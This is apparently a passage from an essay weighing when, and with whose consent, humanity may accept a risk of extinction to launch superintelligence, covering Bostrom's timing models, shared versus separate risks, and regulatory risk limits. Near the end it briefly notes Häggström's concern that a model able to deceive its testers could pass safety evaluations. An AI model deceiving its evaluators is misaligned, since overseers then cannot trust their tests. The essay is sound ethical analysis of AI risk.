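Bostrom expects safety research to make only moderate progress before the decisive system exists, because researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it does, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then perhaps another year of fast progress before the easier problems run out and research slows again.

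Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, halves over the first year, and then falls by only a tenth each year. People should wait out the first year, because cutting the risk by ten percentage points far outweighs the deaths of the 2.4 percent or so of the population who would die in the meantime for lack of the new medicine. They should then launch, because a second year would cut the risk by only one more point, and as many people would die waiting as in the first.

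Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the early stage to reach the point where safety research is most productive. This is the least secure part of his argument because it assumes a burst of progress at the end. If safety research needs decades of theory before the right tests can be designed, hurrying through the early stage would cut the time that matters most.

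He also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version, the risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new safety test each time they have reduced it by another fifth. Safer systems are more likely to pass, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom stresses that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their minds based on the results.

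A real pause could also go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A government could exempt military projects or turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. Bostrom lists more than a dozen such problems, which is partly why he won't draw policy conclusions from the timing model. These are arguments against badly designed pauses, and they don't make a high-risk launch safer.

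### What if the cures could come another way?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign for a global ban on superintelligence, call "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they think a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick and dying people it was supposed to save. They would rather speed up ordinary biomedical research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and use AI systems that are too narrow to be dangerous. People who will die before the cures arrive could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

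The break-even risk is much lower if ordinary medicine or narrow AI would deliver the cures anyway. In Jones's second model, with a gamma of 2, it is 29 percent when the dangerous AI brings both faster growth and halved mortality. It drops to about 4 percent if mortality would halve without that AI, leaving faster growth as its only contribution, and to about 18 percent if safer methods would deliver half of the reduction in mortality.

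Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for fifty years. Most people alive now would survive until then, and the wait would do them less harm than a ten-year wait at present death rates. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly, partly because new treatments need clinical trials. But a drug discovered by a superintelligence would also need testing, and his main model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches. If the benefits took twenty years to arrive, the break-even risk at a 3 percent discount rate would be 21 percent instead of 44 percent.

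Once the health gain is very large, its exact size matters little. Replacing 1,400 years of life with a million would hardly change the best time to launch, because the model depends on how many people die while waiting, and an unageing person already has almost no risk of dying. But if superintelligence only ended the diseases of ageing, adding about 17 years, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year would rise from 8 months to about 12 years. The short delays in Bostrom's tables therefore depend on a very large health gain, for which there is little evidence.

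Brain preservation is the weakest of Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestions, because nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. A person who gave it an even chance of working would still have reason to be more patient, since she would lose only about half as much by dying during the wait. If the risk were halving every year, she should wait about one year longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the sick would be better off without the gamble depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose a man with two years to live believes that superintelligence could cure him in time. Other methods would have to give him a better than 5 percent chance if superintelligence is 95 percent likely to kill everyone, but a better than 95 percent chance if it is only 5 percent likely to. For most fatal diseases, medicine offers nothing close to 95 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that someone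 who doesn't expect a rogue superintelligence to kill us has a different disagreement with them. At low risks, their argument is much stronger for a healthy person, who loses little by letting other research go first.

### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. The table uses Bostrom's formula to show how low the risk must fall for the delay to be worth it for the average person in his model, with no discounting.

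| Risk if launched today | After one extra year | After two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% or less | 0.3% or less |
| 10% | 7.8% or less | 5.5% or less |
| 20% | 18% or less | 16% or less |

Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should support a two-year delay even if she expects it to remove only a fifth of that risk. At 10 percent, a two-year delay would have to remove nearly half the risk. At 5 percent, it would have to remove almost all of it, but a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it nearly halved the risk. In the model, the best delay is about one or two years for a 10 percent risk that falls by half or more each year.

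The figures would favour a delay more if superintelligence improved health less, or if people also valued humanity's survival for its own sake. They would favour it less if the extra time came too early to be useful. Two years spent testing a finished system could easily halve a 10 percent risk if Bostrom is right about the burst of progress at the end, but two years spent waiting for the system to exist might not.

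## Is one risk shared by everyone worse than the same risk taken separately?

Suppose all 8 billion people face a 5 percent risk of death. If the risks are independent, each person has her own revolver with twenty chambers and one bullet. If the risk is shared, one trigger pull of a single such revolver kills either everyone or no one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million, in both cases.

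With separate draws, the death toll would almost certainly fall within 100,000 of that 400 million average, because its standard deviation is the square root of 8 billion × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 19,500. Four hundred million is more than the population of the United States and over six years' worth of ordinary deaths worldwide. A shared draw would kill either nobody or everybody.

| | Separate draws | One shared draw |
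|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 5% | 5% |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | 400 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 5% |
| Deaths among a survivor's 100 closest friends and relatives | about 5 | none |

Someone who cares only about her own chance of survival should be indifferent between one draw for the whole group and a separate draw for each person, and someone who also cares about her friends should prefer the shared draw. Yet many people think the shared draw is much worse.

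### One coin or seven billion

In 2012, the economist Steven Landsburg posed a harsher version of this choice on his blog, The Big Questions. An evil alien can either flip one coin and destroy all human life if it lands heads, or flip 7 billion coins, one for each person, and kill everyone whose coin lands heads.

Landsburg gives an argument for each choice. A person's own risk is 50 percent either way, but if she survives a single coin flipped for everyone, her life goes on as before, while if she survives separate coins, she has lost about half the people she loves. So she should choose the single coin. But the single coin has an even chance of wiping out all future generations. After the separate coins, people would go on having children, and in the very long run they would forget the alien. Landsburg thinks a person's answer shows how much she believes we owe to future generations.

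Most readers who gave a clear answer chose separate coins, but not always for that reason. One wanted to rule out everyone dying, and said he would choose the same way even if the alien had sterilised everyone first. Another thought the last thousand humans were worth more than any other thousand. Readers who chose the single coin mostly wanted to avoid leaving survivors to grieve. One wrote, "If we are all gone, there is no one left to weep." Another expected governments and economies to collapse if separate coins killed half of humanity. That reason is weaker at a 5 percent risk, since a society can probably survive losing one person in twenty.

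Grief is a good argument for taking a risk together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who have to fly when one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, exactly one of them dies and three mourn. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all of them live. Each person's risk is one in four in both cases, and Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together. But the American president and vice-president don't fly together, because somebody has to govern if one of them dies. Humanity resembles the family because people would grieve for one another, but it also resembles the government because nobody could take over if everyone died.

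People may also care about being remembered. In a follow-up in The Big Questions' *Monthly Archive for March, 2012* (2012), Landsburg imagined having to kill two people out of two childless couples. All four ask him to kill one from each couple, so that whoever dies will have a loving spouse to remember them. About half of his readers thought he should respect their unanimous wish. The rest thought that the wishes of the dead don't count, and that one happy couple is better than two widowed people.

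### The people who would never be born

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is far worse than its death toll alone would make it. In *Reasons and Persons*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 1 percent of people survive, they can rebuild, and nearly all of human history may still be to come.

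The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar point on his old blog, Slate Star Codex, in a review of the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He imagined Eve challenging Adam to a motorcycle race in the Garden of Eden. Only two people are in danger, but a fatal crash would also prevent everyone since from being born.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future would contain at least 10 million billion lives. People alive today have about 320 billion years of life left, at 40 years each. Bostrom's future contains a billion billion years of life, about 3 million times as many. Suppose a successful gamble gives everyone now alive 1,400 years and makes no difference to later generations. If every year of life counts equally, present or future, the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to about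 1 in 90,000. To accept a 5 percent risk, a person would have to value a year of future life at no more than about a five-thousandth of a year of present life.

These figures assume that the future will be long and that the gamble can affect it only by ending it. If a successful launch also protected humanity from other dangers, the break-even risk could be much higher. For example, if humanity otherwise had a 20 percent chance of destroying itself in some other way, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the break-even risk would be about 20 percent, however many people the future holds.

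But anyone who counts future people has little reason to hurry. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if the aim is to maximise the number of worthwhile lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his recent work on the timing of superintelligence, the best delays are mostly a few years or less, but that work takes the person-affecting view, so the two results don't contradict each other. Bostrom says that a version including future generations "might never get done".

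On that view, none of these missing lives counts against the gamble, because somebody who never exists can't be deprived of anything. Nobody thinks a couple who decide not to have a third child have wronged that child. One of Landsburg's readers made the related point, about his alien, that how many people we should bring into existence is a separate question from how well we should treat those who will exist anyway.

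The view has awkward consequences, though. It gives no reason to object if everyone alive happily agreed to be sterilised in return for a slightly more comfortable life. Taken strictly, it also gives no reason to avoid conceiving a child who would live in agony, since before conception there is nobody to harm. Most people who hold the view still want to count that agony as a reason against having the child, without counting a happy life as a reason to have one, and philosophers have struggled to explain why the two cases differ. It seems reasonable to give future people some weight, but less than the full weight that leads to 1 in 90,000. Even a little weight makes the shared draw worse than the separate ones.

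### Why Jones's planner sees no difference

Jones admits that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both. He grants that people who see a difference might set lower cutoffs than his.

The planner's indifference is surprising, since the planner also counts future people. It results from Jones's assumption of fixed birth and death rates, under which a population that loses 5 percent of its people stays 5 percent smaller than it would have been, forever. Separate draws therefore eliminate 5 percent of all future lives for certain, while a shared draw has a 5 percent chance of eliminating all of them, so the average loss is the same.

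Real populations don't behave like this. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people, and the population eventually recovered. If land, resources or people's choices determine how many people live on Earth in the long run, 400 million deaths would leave the population of the year 3000 almost unchanged. Separate draws would then kill part of one generation, while a shared draw would put every generation at risk. Jones's equivalence therefore depends on an assumption he made to keep the model simple.

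### Unfinished work and second chances

When one person dies, a colleague can finish her proof, and her children can inherit the farm and the family recipes. If everyone dies at once, everything people were building for later generations ends too. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that this matters more to us than we realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Many people would then see much less point in a great deal of what they do, from cancer research to raising children.

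Scheffler's argument doesn't rely on the interests of unborn people. If he is right, people alive now want humanity to continue, and a person-affecting view that leaves out this wish omits something they care about. It is less clear how much the wish should count in the gamble, because a shared draw that killed everyone instantly would leave nobody to feel that their work had become pointless.

Survivors can also learn. Thalidomide and leaded petrol did great harm, but people found out and stopped using them. When people take a risk separately, a few can go first and show the rest how large it is. If a thousand volunteers took a pill that stops ageing but kills one taker in twenty, about fifty would die, and doctors would know that the risk was probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Everyone else could then decide whether to take it or wait for a better pill. A shared risk can't be tested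 on a few people first. Estimates of it may be wrong by a factor of ten, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to correct them.

This practical difference is a good reason to demand better odds from a shared draw, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

### What surveys find about catastrophes

Economists call a person "catastrophe-averse" if they prefer the less spread-out of two gambles with the same expected number of deaths. Such a person would rather people took the risk separately than shared one draw. The shared draw is as spread out as a gamble can be, because either no one dies or all 8 billion people do.

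Surveys mostly suggest that people prefer a risk bunched into one event to the same risk spread across separate events. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 suggest this preference, 3 suggest the opposite, known as catastrophe aversion, and 3 are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. A Swedish road safety study found that members of the public would rather prevent frequent accidents with one death each than rare accidents with many, while public officials had no clear preference.

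These answers may have little to do with catastrophe itself. In one of Rheinberger's studies, respondents said planners should answer for many small accidents but treated rare large ones as bad luck. In a study by Keller and Sarin, 52 of 53 people chose to divide a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders, giving each a 10 percent risk of dying, instead of giving it all to half of them and leaving the other half with a 15 percent risk. Equal doses make the number of deaths very slightly less predictable, so the result counts as evidence against catastrophe aversion. But fairness is a much simpler explanation, because respondents almost always chose the option they thought fairer.

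People's preferences also depend on how the choice is worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of respondents chose the certain option. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. A later researcher gave both descriptions at once, and 43 percent chose the certain option.

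Fear of particular technologies seems to have the opposite effect. A survey about electricity generation found strong aversion to nuclear disasters, whereas people asked about road accidents cared more about how often they happened than how many people died.

Regulators sometimes adopt stricter rules than these answers suggest. Several European countries limit the expected frequency of industrial accidents according to their size. Under the Dutch limit for hazardous sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. A planner who applied that attitude to the whole world, by assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, would judge the shared 5 percent draw 20 times as bad as the separate ones. If the planner instead used an estimate from Rheinberger's road survey, in which harm grows more slowly than the death toll, the shared draw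 would be about 62 percent as bad as the separate ones.

Neither figure deserves much trust. The road survey concerned between one and six deaths a year, and the Dutch rule concerns factories. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the rest of the world would have carried on regardless. The studies show how people feel about large accidents, not extinction.

In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most respondents thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but not that extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but from which humanity recovered. More agreed with Parfit when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and more still when told that the future would be very good. Many people seem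 to picture the deaths first and not think about the missing future until someone mentions it, so their first answers are weak evidence that they would give it no weight after reflection.

### Can a planner be fair and avoid catastrophe?

The usual ways of adding up welfare rank the two draws as equally bad. A planner who multiplies expected deaths by a value of a statistical life of $10 million gets a loss of $4 quadrillion in both cases. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner tried to account for the special horror of extinction by raising that value to $28 million, which gave a total of $336 quadrillion for a future population of 12 billion. But a higher value per death only raises the cost of extinction in proportion to the number of people killed, and leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

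A planner could instead add a penalty for deaths that happen together, but that conflicts with fairness. Ralph Keeney, one of the decision analysts who invented Jack the professor, proved in 1980 that when people's risks are independent, spreading a risk more evenly makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a danger will kill one of two people on average. If only one of them is exposed, she is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50 percent risk is fairer, but creates a one in four chance that both die.

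Everyone has the same 5 percent risk in both kinds of draw, so the conflict doesn't arise between them. A planner who cares about equal outcomes rather than equal chances would even prefer the shared draw, since it leaves everyone alive or everyone dead. Some formulas that economists have proposed for measuring social welfare give this result. But few people would count this equality in favour of extinction.

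### Killing 97 percent to save 3 percent

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. A critic of his paper pointed out that, by the formula that puts the break-even risk at 97 percent, people should then also accept a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and gives the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years.

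The arithmetic supports this. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, slightly more than the 320 billion that everyone now alive has left. The critic thought that nearly everybody would find this deal abhorrent. The gamble on extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because in the certain deal the surviving 3 percent could still have descendants. The critic argued that if the certain deal is horrible and the gamble is worse, people should reject the gamble as well.

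Bostrom replied that he meant his simple model to show only that people's life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores, among other things, how the benefits are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that involves killing people differently from letting technology progress, even if the results were the same. And although choosing the 3 percent at random would give everybody an equal chance, the outcomes would be radically unequal, which some people mind.

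The first reply is fair, but the critic pointed out that the same comparison applies to the later models. In one version, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, and people should launch when it reaches 32 percent. The matching deal would kill more than 2.5 billion people for certain. The appeal to unequal outcomes is weak because, as already noted, it makes everyone dying better than a few people surviving.

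Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is more convincing. Imagine that all 8 billion people freely took the pill with a 5 percent risk of death. About 400 million would die, as many as in a deal that killed one person in twenty, but it would be odd to call it a massacre. Much of the horror in the critic's example comes from somebody killing people who never agreed to it. A shared draw also raises this problem of consent, because a bad outcome kills people who refused along with those who accepted.

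The critic's ranking still holds despite this reply. A person who gives some weight to the future should find a shared draw worse than separate draws at the same risk, so she can't apply a break-even risk calculated for separate draws to a draw shared by all of humanity without adjusting it.

### Ten gambles in a row

On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people shouldn't bet everything they have, even on very good odds. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on a coin once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75 percent of the time. If he bets everything each day, his average wealth grows by half daily, to about $7,600 after five days. But that average comes entirely from the 24 percent chance that he wins all five bets, and he has a 76 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

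Under the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet, he should bet half his money each day. His wealth then typically grows by about 14 percent a bet, and a loss never wipes him out. Alexander thinks most technology is a good bet of this kind. Nuclear accidents and bad drugs did damage, but society mostly recovered. Developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If humanity took ten gambles like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a handful of people might die in accidents while everyone else lived in safety and abundance. With ten gambles like AI at the same odds, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

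Lower risks also add up, though more slowly.

| Number of shared gambles | Chance that humanity survives, at 5% each | At 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1 in a million |

If people took the risk separately, each person's chance of surviving would be the same as under a shared risk, but humanity would be much more likely to survive. After ten rounds of separate draws at a 50 percent risk of death, about 8 million of the 8 billion people would still be alive, even with no births. After ten rounds at 5 percent, about 4.8 billion would be.

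The Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so ruin is infinitely bad under the rule. Hardly anyone treats death that way, so the rule doesn't by itself prove that nobody should ever bet everything. Alexander doesn't treat death that way either. He accepts that every technology carries some tiny risk of destroying the world, and he thinks a world where nobody ever tries to build AI would be "pretty depressing".

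His argument also depends on the gambles being repeated. Someone who takes one 5 percent risk and then stops has a 95 percent chance of surviving. The figure for ten gambles would be irrelevant if superintelligence were a single launch that then protected people from later dangers. But if each more powerful system brought a new risk, that figure would apply, and people should judge the first gamble as part of a series.

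A rational player should also become more cautious after winning, at least when the prize is a longer life. A forty-year-old with forty years left loses two years on average by taking a 5 percent risk of death. If she wins an unageing life with 1,400 years ahead of her, she loses 70 years on average by taking the same risk again. If every year counts equally, she needs only 2.1 extra years to justify the first gamble but about 74 to justify the second. At a 3 percent discount rate, no number of extra years would justify the second, because her unageing life is already worth nearly as much as an endless one. The highest risk she should then take to live forever is a little over 2 percent.

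After a successful launch, 8 billion people would have about 11 trillion years left to live. Another shared gamble with a 5 percent risk of death would then lose them 560 billion years on average, more than the total that people alive today have left now.

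## Who may accept such a risk on behalf of others?

A man who plays Russian roulette alone may be foolish, but he is risking his own life. If he points the revolver at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, he wrongs her even if the chamber is empty. He would still wrong her if he left a fortune on her bedside table, or if she might have agreed had he woken her. Her break-even risk gives her a reason to accept or refuse the gamble, but it doesn't give him the right to accept it for her.

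Anyone who launches an AI with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on eight billion people. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei put the risk from advanced AI at 10 to 25 percent. His willingness to go ahead at those odds shows, at most, what risk he would accept for himself.

### Why not forbid all imposed risk?

The simplest rule, that nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without permission, would forbid driving. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, which is roughly 20 micromorts for each resident, and they don't ask pedestrians for permission. The rule would also forbid flying planes over houses and going to work with flu.

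In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the risk of harming someone must be before imposing it no longer violates her rights. A right against every risk would leave everybody unable to act, including the people it was meant to protect, but there is no obvious place to draw the line. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), by Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, surveys the attempts to draw one.

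The opposite rule would allow any risk if the total gains exceed the total losses. That permits driving, but it would also let a company expose one village to a deadly chemical if enough customers elsewhere got cheaper paint. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that adding up gains and losses this way leaves out who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. A workable theory has to permit driving but forbid the company from exposing the village.

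### Asking everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver asks his passengers whether he should try. Any sane passenger would refuse. The prize is too small for the refusal to show much about AI, but the driver did at least ask. If two passengers had been rushing to a hospital and wanted to jump, the third could still have got out first.

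When a group shares a single gamble, no member can opt out. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. According to Häggström, Hansson argued in 2006 that this idea doesn't carry over to large engineering projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one objector could stop any dam or airport. With anything weaker than a veto, some people couldn't refuse, so it wouldn't be informed consent.

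Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says neither condition holds at present. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the standard at a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority vote would be much better than no vote, but it wouldn't solve the problem of consent. If 60 percent of the world's 8 billion people accepted a 5 percent risk of death, the other 3.2 billion would face it against their will or without a say. About 2 billion people are under fifteen and couldn't vote. Majorities can fairly set taxes partly because the losing side can win the next election and change them, but a later election couldn't reverse these deaths.

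Voters would also need to know the risk, and published estimates for AI range from almost zero to near certainty. They could still vote on a maximum acceptable risk and leave experts to judge whether a system met it.

Governments have taken such risks without asking the public. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But few people would consider this a good way to make such decisions.

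### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because the pedestrian it endangers also rides in cars, eats food delivered by truck, and endangers other pedestrians when she drives.

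A 5 percent risk of death is about 2,500 times the risk that American drivers impose on pedestrians each year, so the benefit would have to be enormous. A life without ageing might be large enough, but the exchange also has to be fair. A farmer in Malawi would face the same 5 percent risk as the staff of an AI company in California, though he imposes no comparable risk on them. They would probably get the anti-ageing medicine first, along with the money. Effective HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries around 1996, but most Africans who needed them waited another decade.

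By Hansson's test, a 5 percent draw could be fair to the farmer only if the treatment reached him too, reasonably soon. Companies and governments could promise that in advance, but it is hard to see who could enforce the promise.

### A better prospect for each person

The philosopher Johann Frick asks whether the gamble improves the prospects of every person who faces it. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he imagines a million children facing a virus that will kill them all. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks doctors may choose the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because before the injections it offers each child better prospects.

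At a failure rate of 5 percent, the second vaccine would be the better bet only if life with a paralysed leg were worth less than 95 on a scale where healthy life is 100. Many people who have lost the use of a leg would rate it higher. So on Frick's view, the size of the risk matters, and so does the child's own valuation of what she stands to gain.

AI is a hard case because accepting a 5 percent risk of death in order to stop ageing would increase almost everyone's life expectancy, yet 42 percent of the Americans in one survey turned down an immortality pill that carried no risk. Some of them would welcome a cure for cancer, but probably not at a 5 percent risk of death. If the gamble has to be better for every person by their own standards, one person who is content to refuse can block it.

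Frick adds a second condition, that every stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person at that time. Suppose scientists could cure a disease by choosing a few people by lottery and performing fatal experiments on them. Before the lottery, the plan improves everyone's odds, but afterwards someone has to force the losers into the experiments, and no one could justify that to them. The 97 percent deal from the critic of Bostrom's paper would fail this condition if officials picked the victims and then killed them. An AI launch meets it because it singles nobody out. But Frick treats better prospects as one moral consideration among several, so meeting the condition wouldn't by itself make the launch permissible.

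Consent is the most demanding of these standards, and no project on this scale has ever met it. A project could in principle offer each person a fair exchange and a better prospect, but a 5 percent risk of death makes that difficult for people who value the prize less than its promoters do.

### What regulators allow

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr made the first well-known attempt to measure how much imposed risk people tolerate. He compared deaths per hour of exposure in activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, with those in activities they can't easily avoid, such as living with an electricity supply. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. By that ratio, someone who would choose a 5 percent risk of death for a given prize should tolerate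 only about 50 micromorts (0.005 percent) when somebody else imposes the risk.

The factor of a thousand is shaky. Starr compared only a handful of activities and assumed that people approve of the risks they live with. When Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked his data in 1975, they found that the results depended heavily on the method. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues then asked people directly about acceptable risk in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their respondents did want stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control.

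Regulators draw the same distinction, but with a much smaller gap. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the normal limit on a worker's risk of death from the job at 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. The agency regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limits, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

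| Limit | Micromorts | Compared with one 5 percent draw (50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, per year | 1,000 | 50 years at the limit |
| Member of the public, per year | 100 | 500 years at the limit |
| Broadly acceptable, per year | 1 | 50,000 years at the limit |

A single draw looks worse than it should when compared with a yearly limit, because it happens only once. Spread over forty years, a 5 percent risk comes to 1,250 micromorts a year, which is still twelve times the limit for the public and a little above the limit for workers.

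The agency also considers a site intolerable if the risk of an accident there killing fifty or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. At that limit, a site would take about 250 years to reach a 5 percent chance of such an accident.

These limits were set for factories and power stations, which give their neighbours jobs and electricity but not extra centuries of life. Patients accept much higher risks because they stand to gain much more. The limits show how much protection people normally get when most of the benefit goes to someone else, but they don't prove that accepting a 5 percent risk of death is wrong.

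### Thresholds for AI

The best precedent for a limit on extinction risk dates from the Second World War, when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped it if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, said that such a fire was impossible and that no such probability had existed. Häggström points out that a report on the question, which came out in 1946, a year after the test, ended by calling for more work.

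In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and his students at MIT asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark estimated it at around 90 percent, about 300,000 times Compton's limit.

Scott Aaronson's limit of 2 percent is the best known from a computer scientist. It is his personal view, and 200 times what the British agency lets a factory impose on its neighbours in a year. Häggström declines to give a number, though he puts his limit far below the present risk, which he thinks is at least 10 percent. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses, so he doesn't conclude that such a risk is forbidden. About 8,000 people also die of ordinary causes every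 70 minutes, so a product that brought major cures forward by a day could easily save more lives than the expected loss.

Whoever sets a limit must also specify what it applies to. If every new model carried an allowed 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A yearly limit, or a single limit for the whole technology, would keep the permitted risk from growing with the number of releases.

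The companies' own frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without stating how likely it is to kill anyone. As Häggström describes it, OpenAI's first framework rated each model from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and used the highest of these as the overall rating. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, and began releasing it with restrictions two days later. That may have been reasonable, since safeguards can make a capable model less dangerous, but a member of the public couldn't tell from the rating whether her risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million.

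Häggström doubts that companies could show they had met a numerical limit. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model able to deceive its testers could pass by doing so. The tests also require staff to use the model before anyone knows it is safe. He would put the burden of proof on the developers, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines.

### A 25-year-old and an 85-year-old

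An American man of 25 has about 55 years left, and an American woman of 85 has about six. A single draw would either kill them both or give them both an unageing life of about 1,400 years. The table shows the highest risk each should accept if the choice is now or never. The calculation treats their remaining years as certain and includes the same reasons for caution as the earlier calculations for the pill.

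| What they take into account | Man of 25 | Woman of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 96% | 99.6% |
| Discounting at 3 percent | 17% | 83% |
| Discounting, falling value of extra years, and losses counted double | 7% | 58% |

At a 5 percent risk, both should accept, though his break-even risk is only slightly higher. The prize is also uncertain. If a successful launch has only a one in four chance of stopping ageing in time for them, and both discount at 3 percent, his break-even risk falls to 5 percent and hers to 55 percent.

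The conflict is much sharper if the launch can be delayed. His chance of dying this year is about 0.2 percent and hers is about 10 percent. Suppose safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year. If we put each person's yearly risk of death into Bostrom's timing formula, without discounting, she should want to launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe is below about 48 percent. If that risk is 5 percent now, he should want to wait more than thirteen years, until it has fallen to around 1.2 percent. By then, fewer than one in ten of today's 85-year-olds would be alive.

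Around two in five people are under 25, and only about one in fifty is over 80. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent yearly risk of death. That fits an average of forty remaining years, but it is well above the share of people who die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of people. Most deaths of people now alive are decades away. With 0.8 percent in his formula and a launch risk that falls by a tenth a year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, rather than 18.6 percent. That threshold would rise as they aged.

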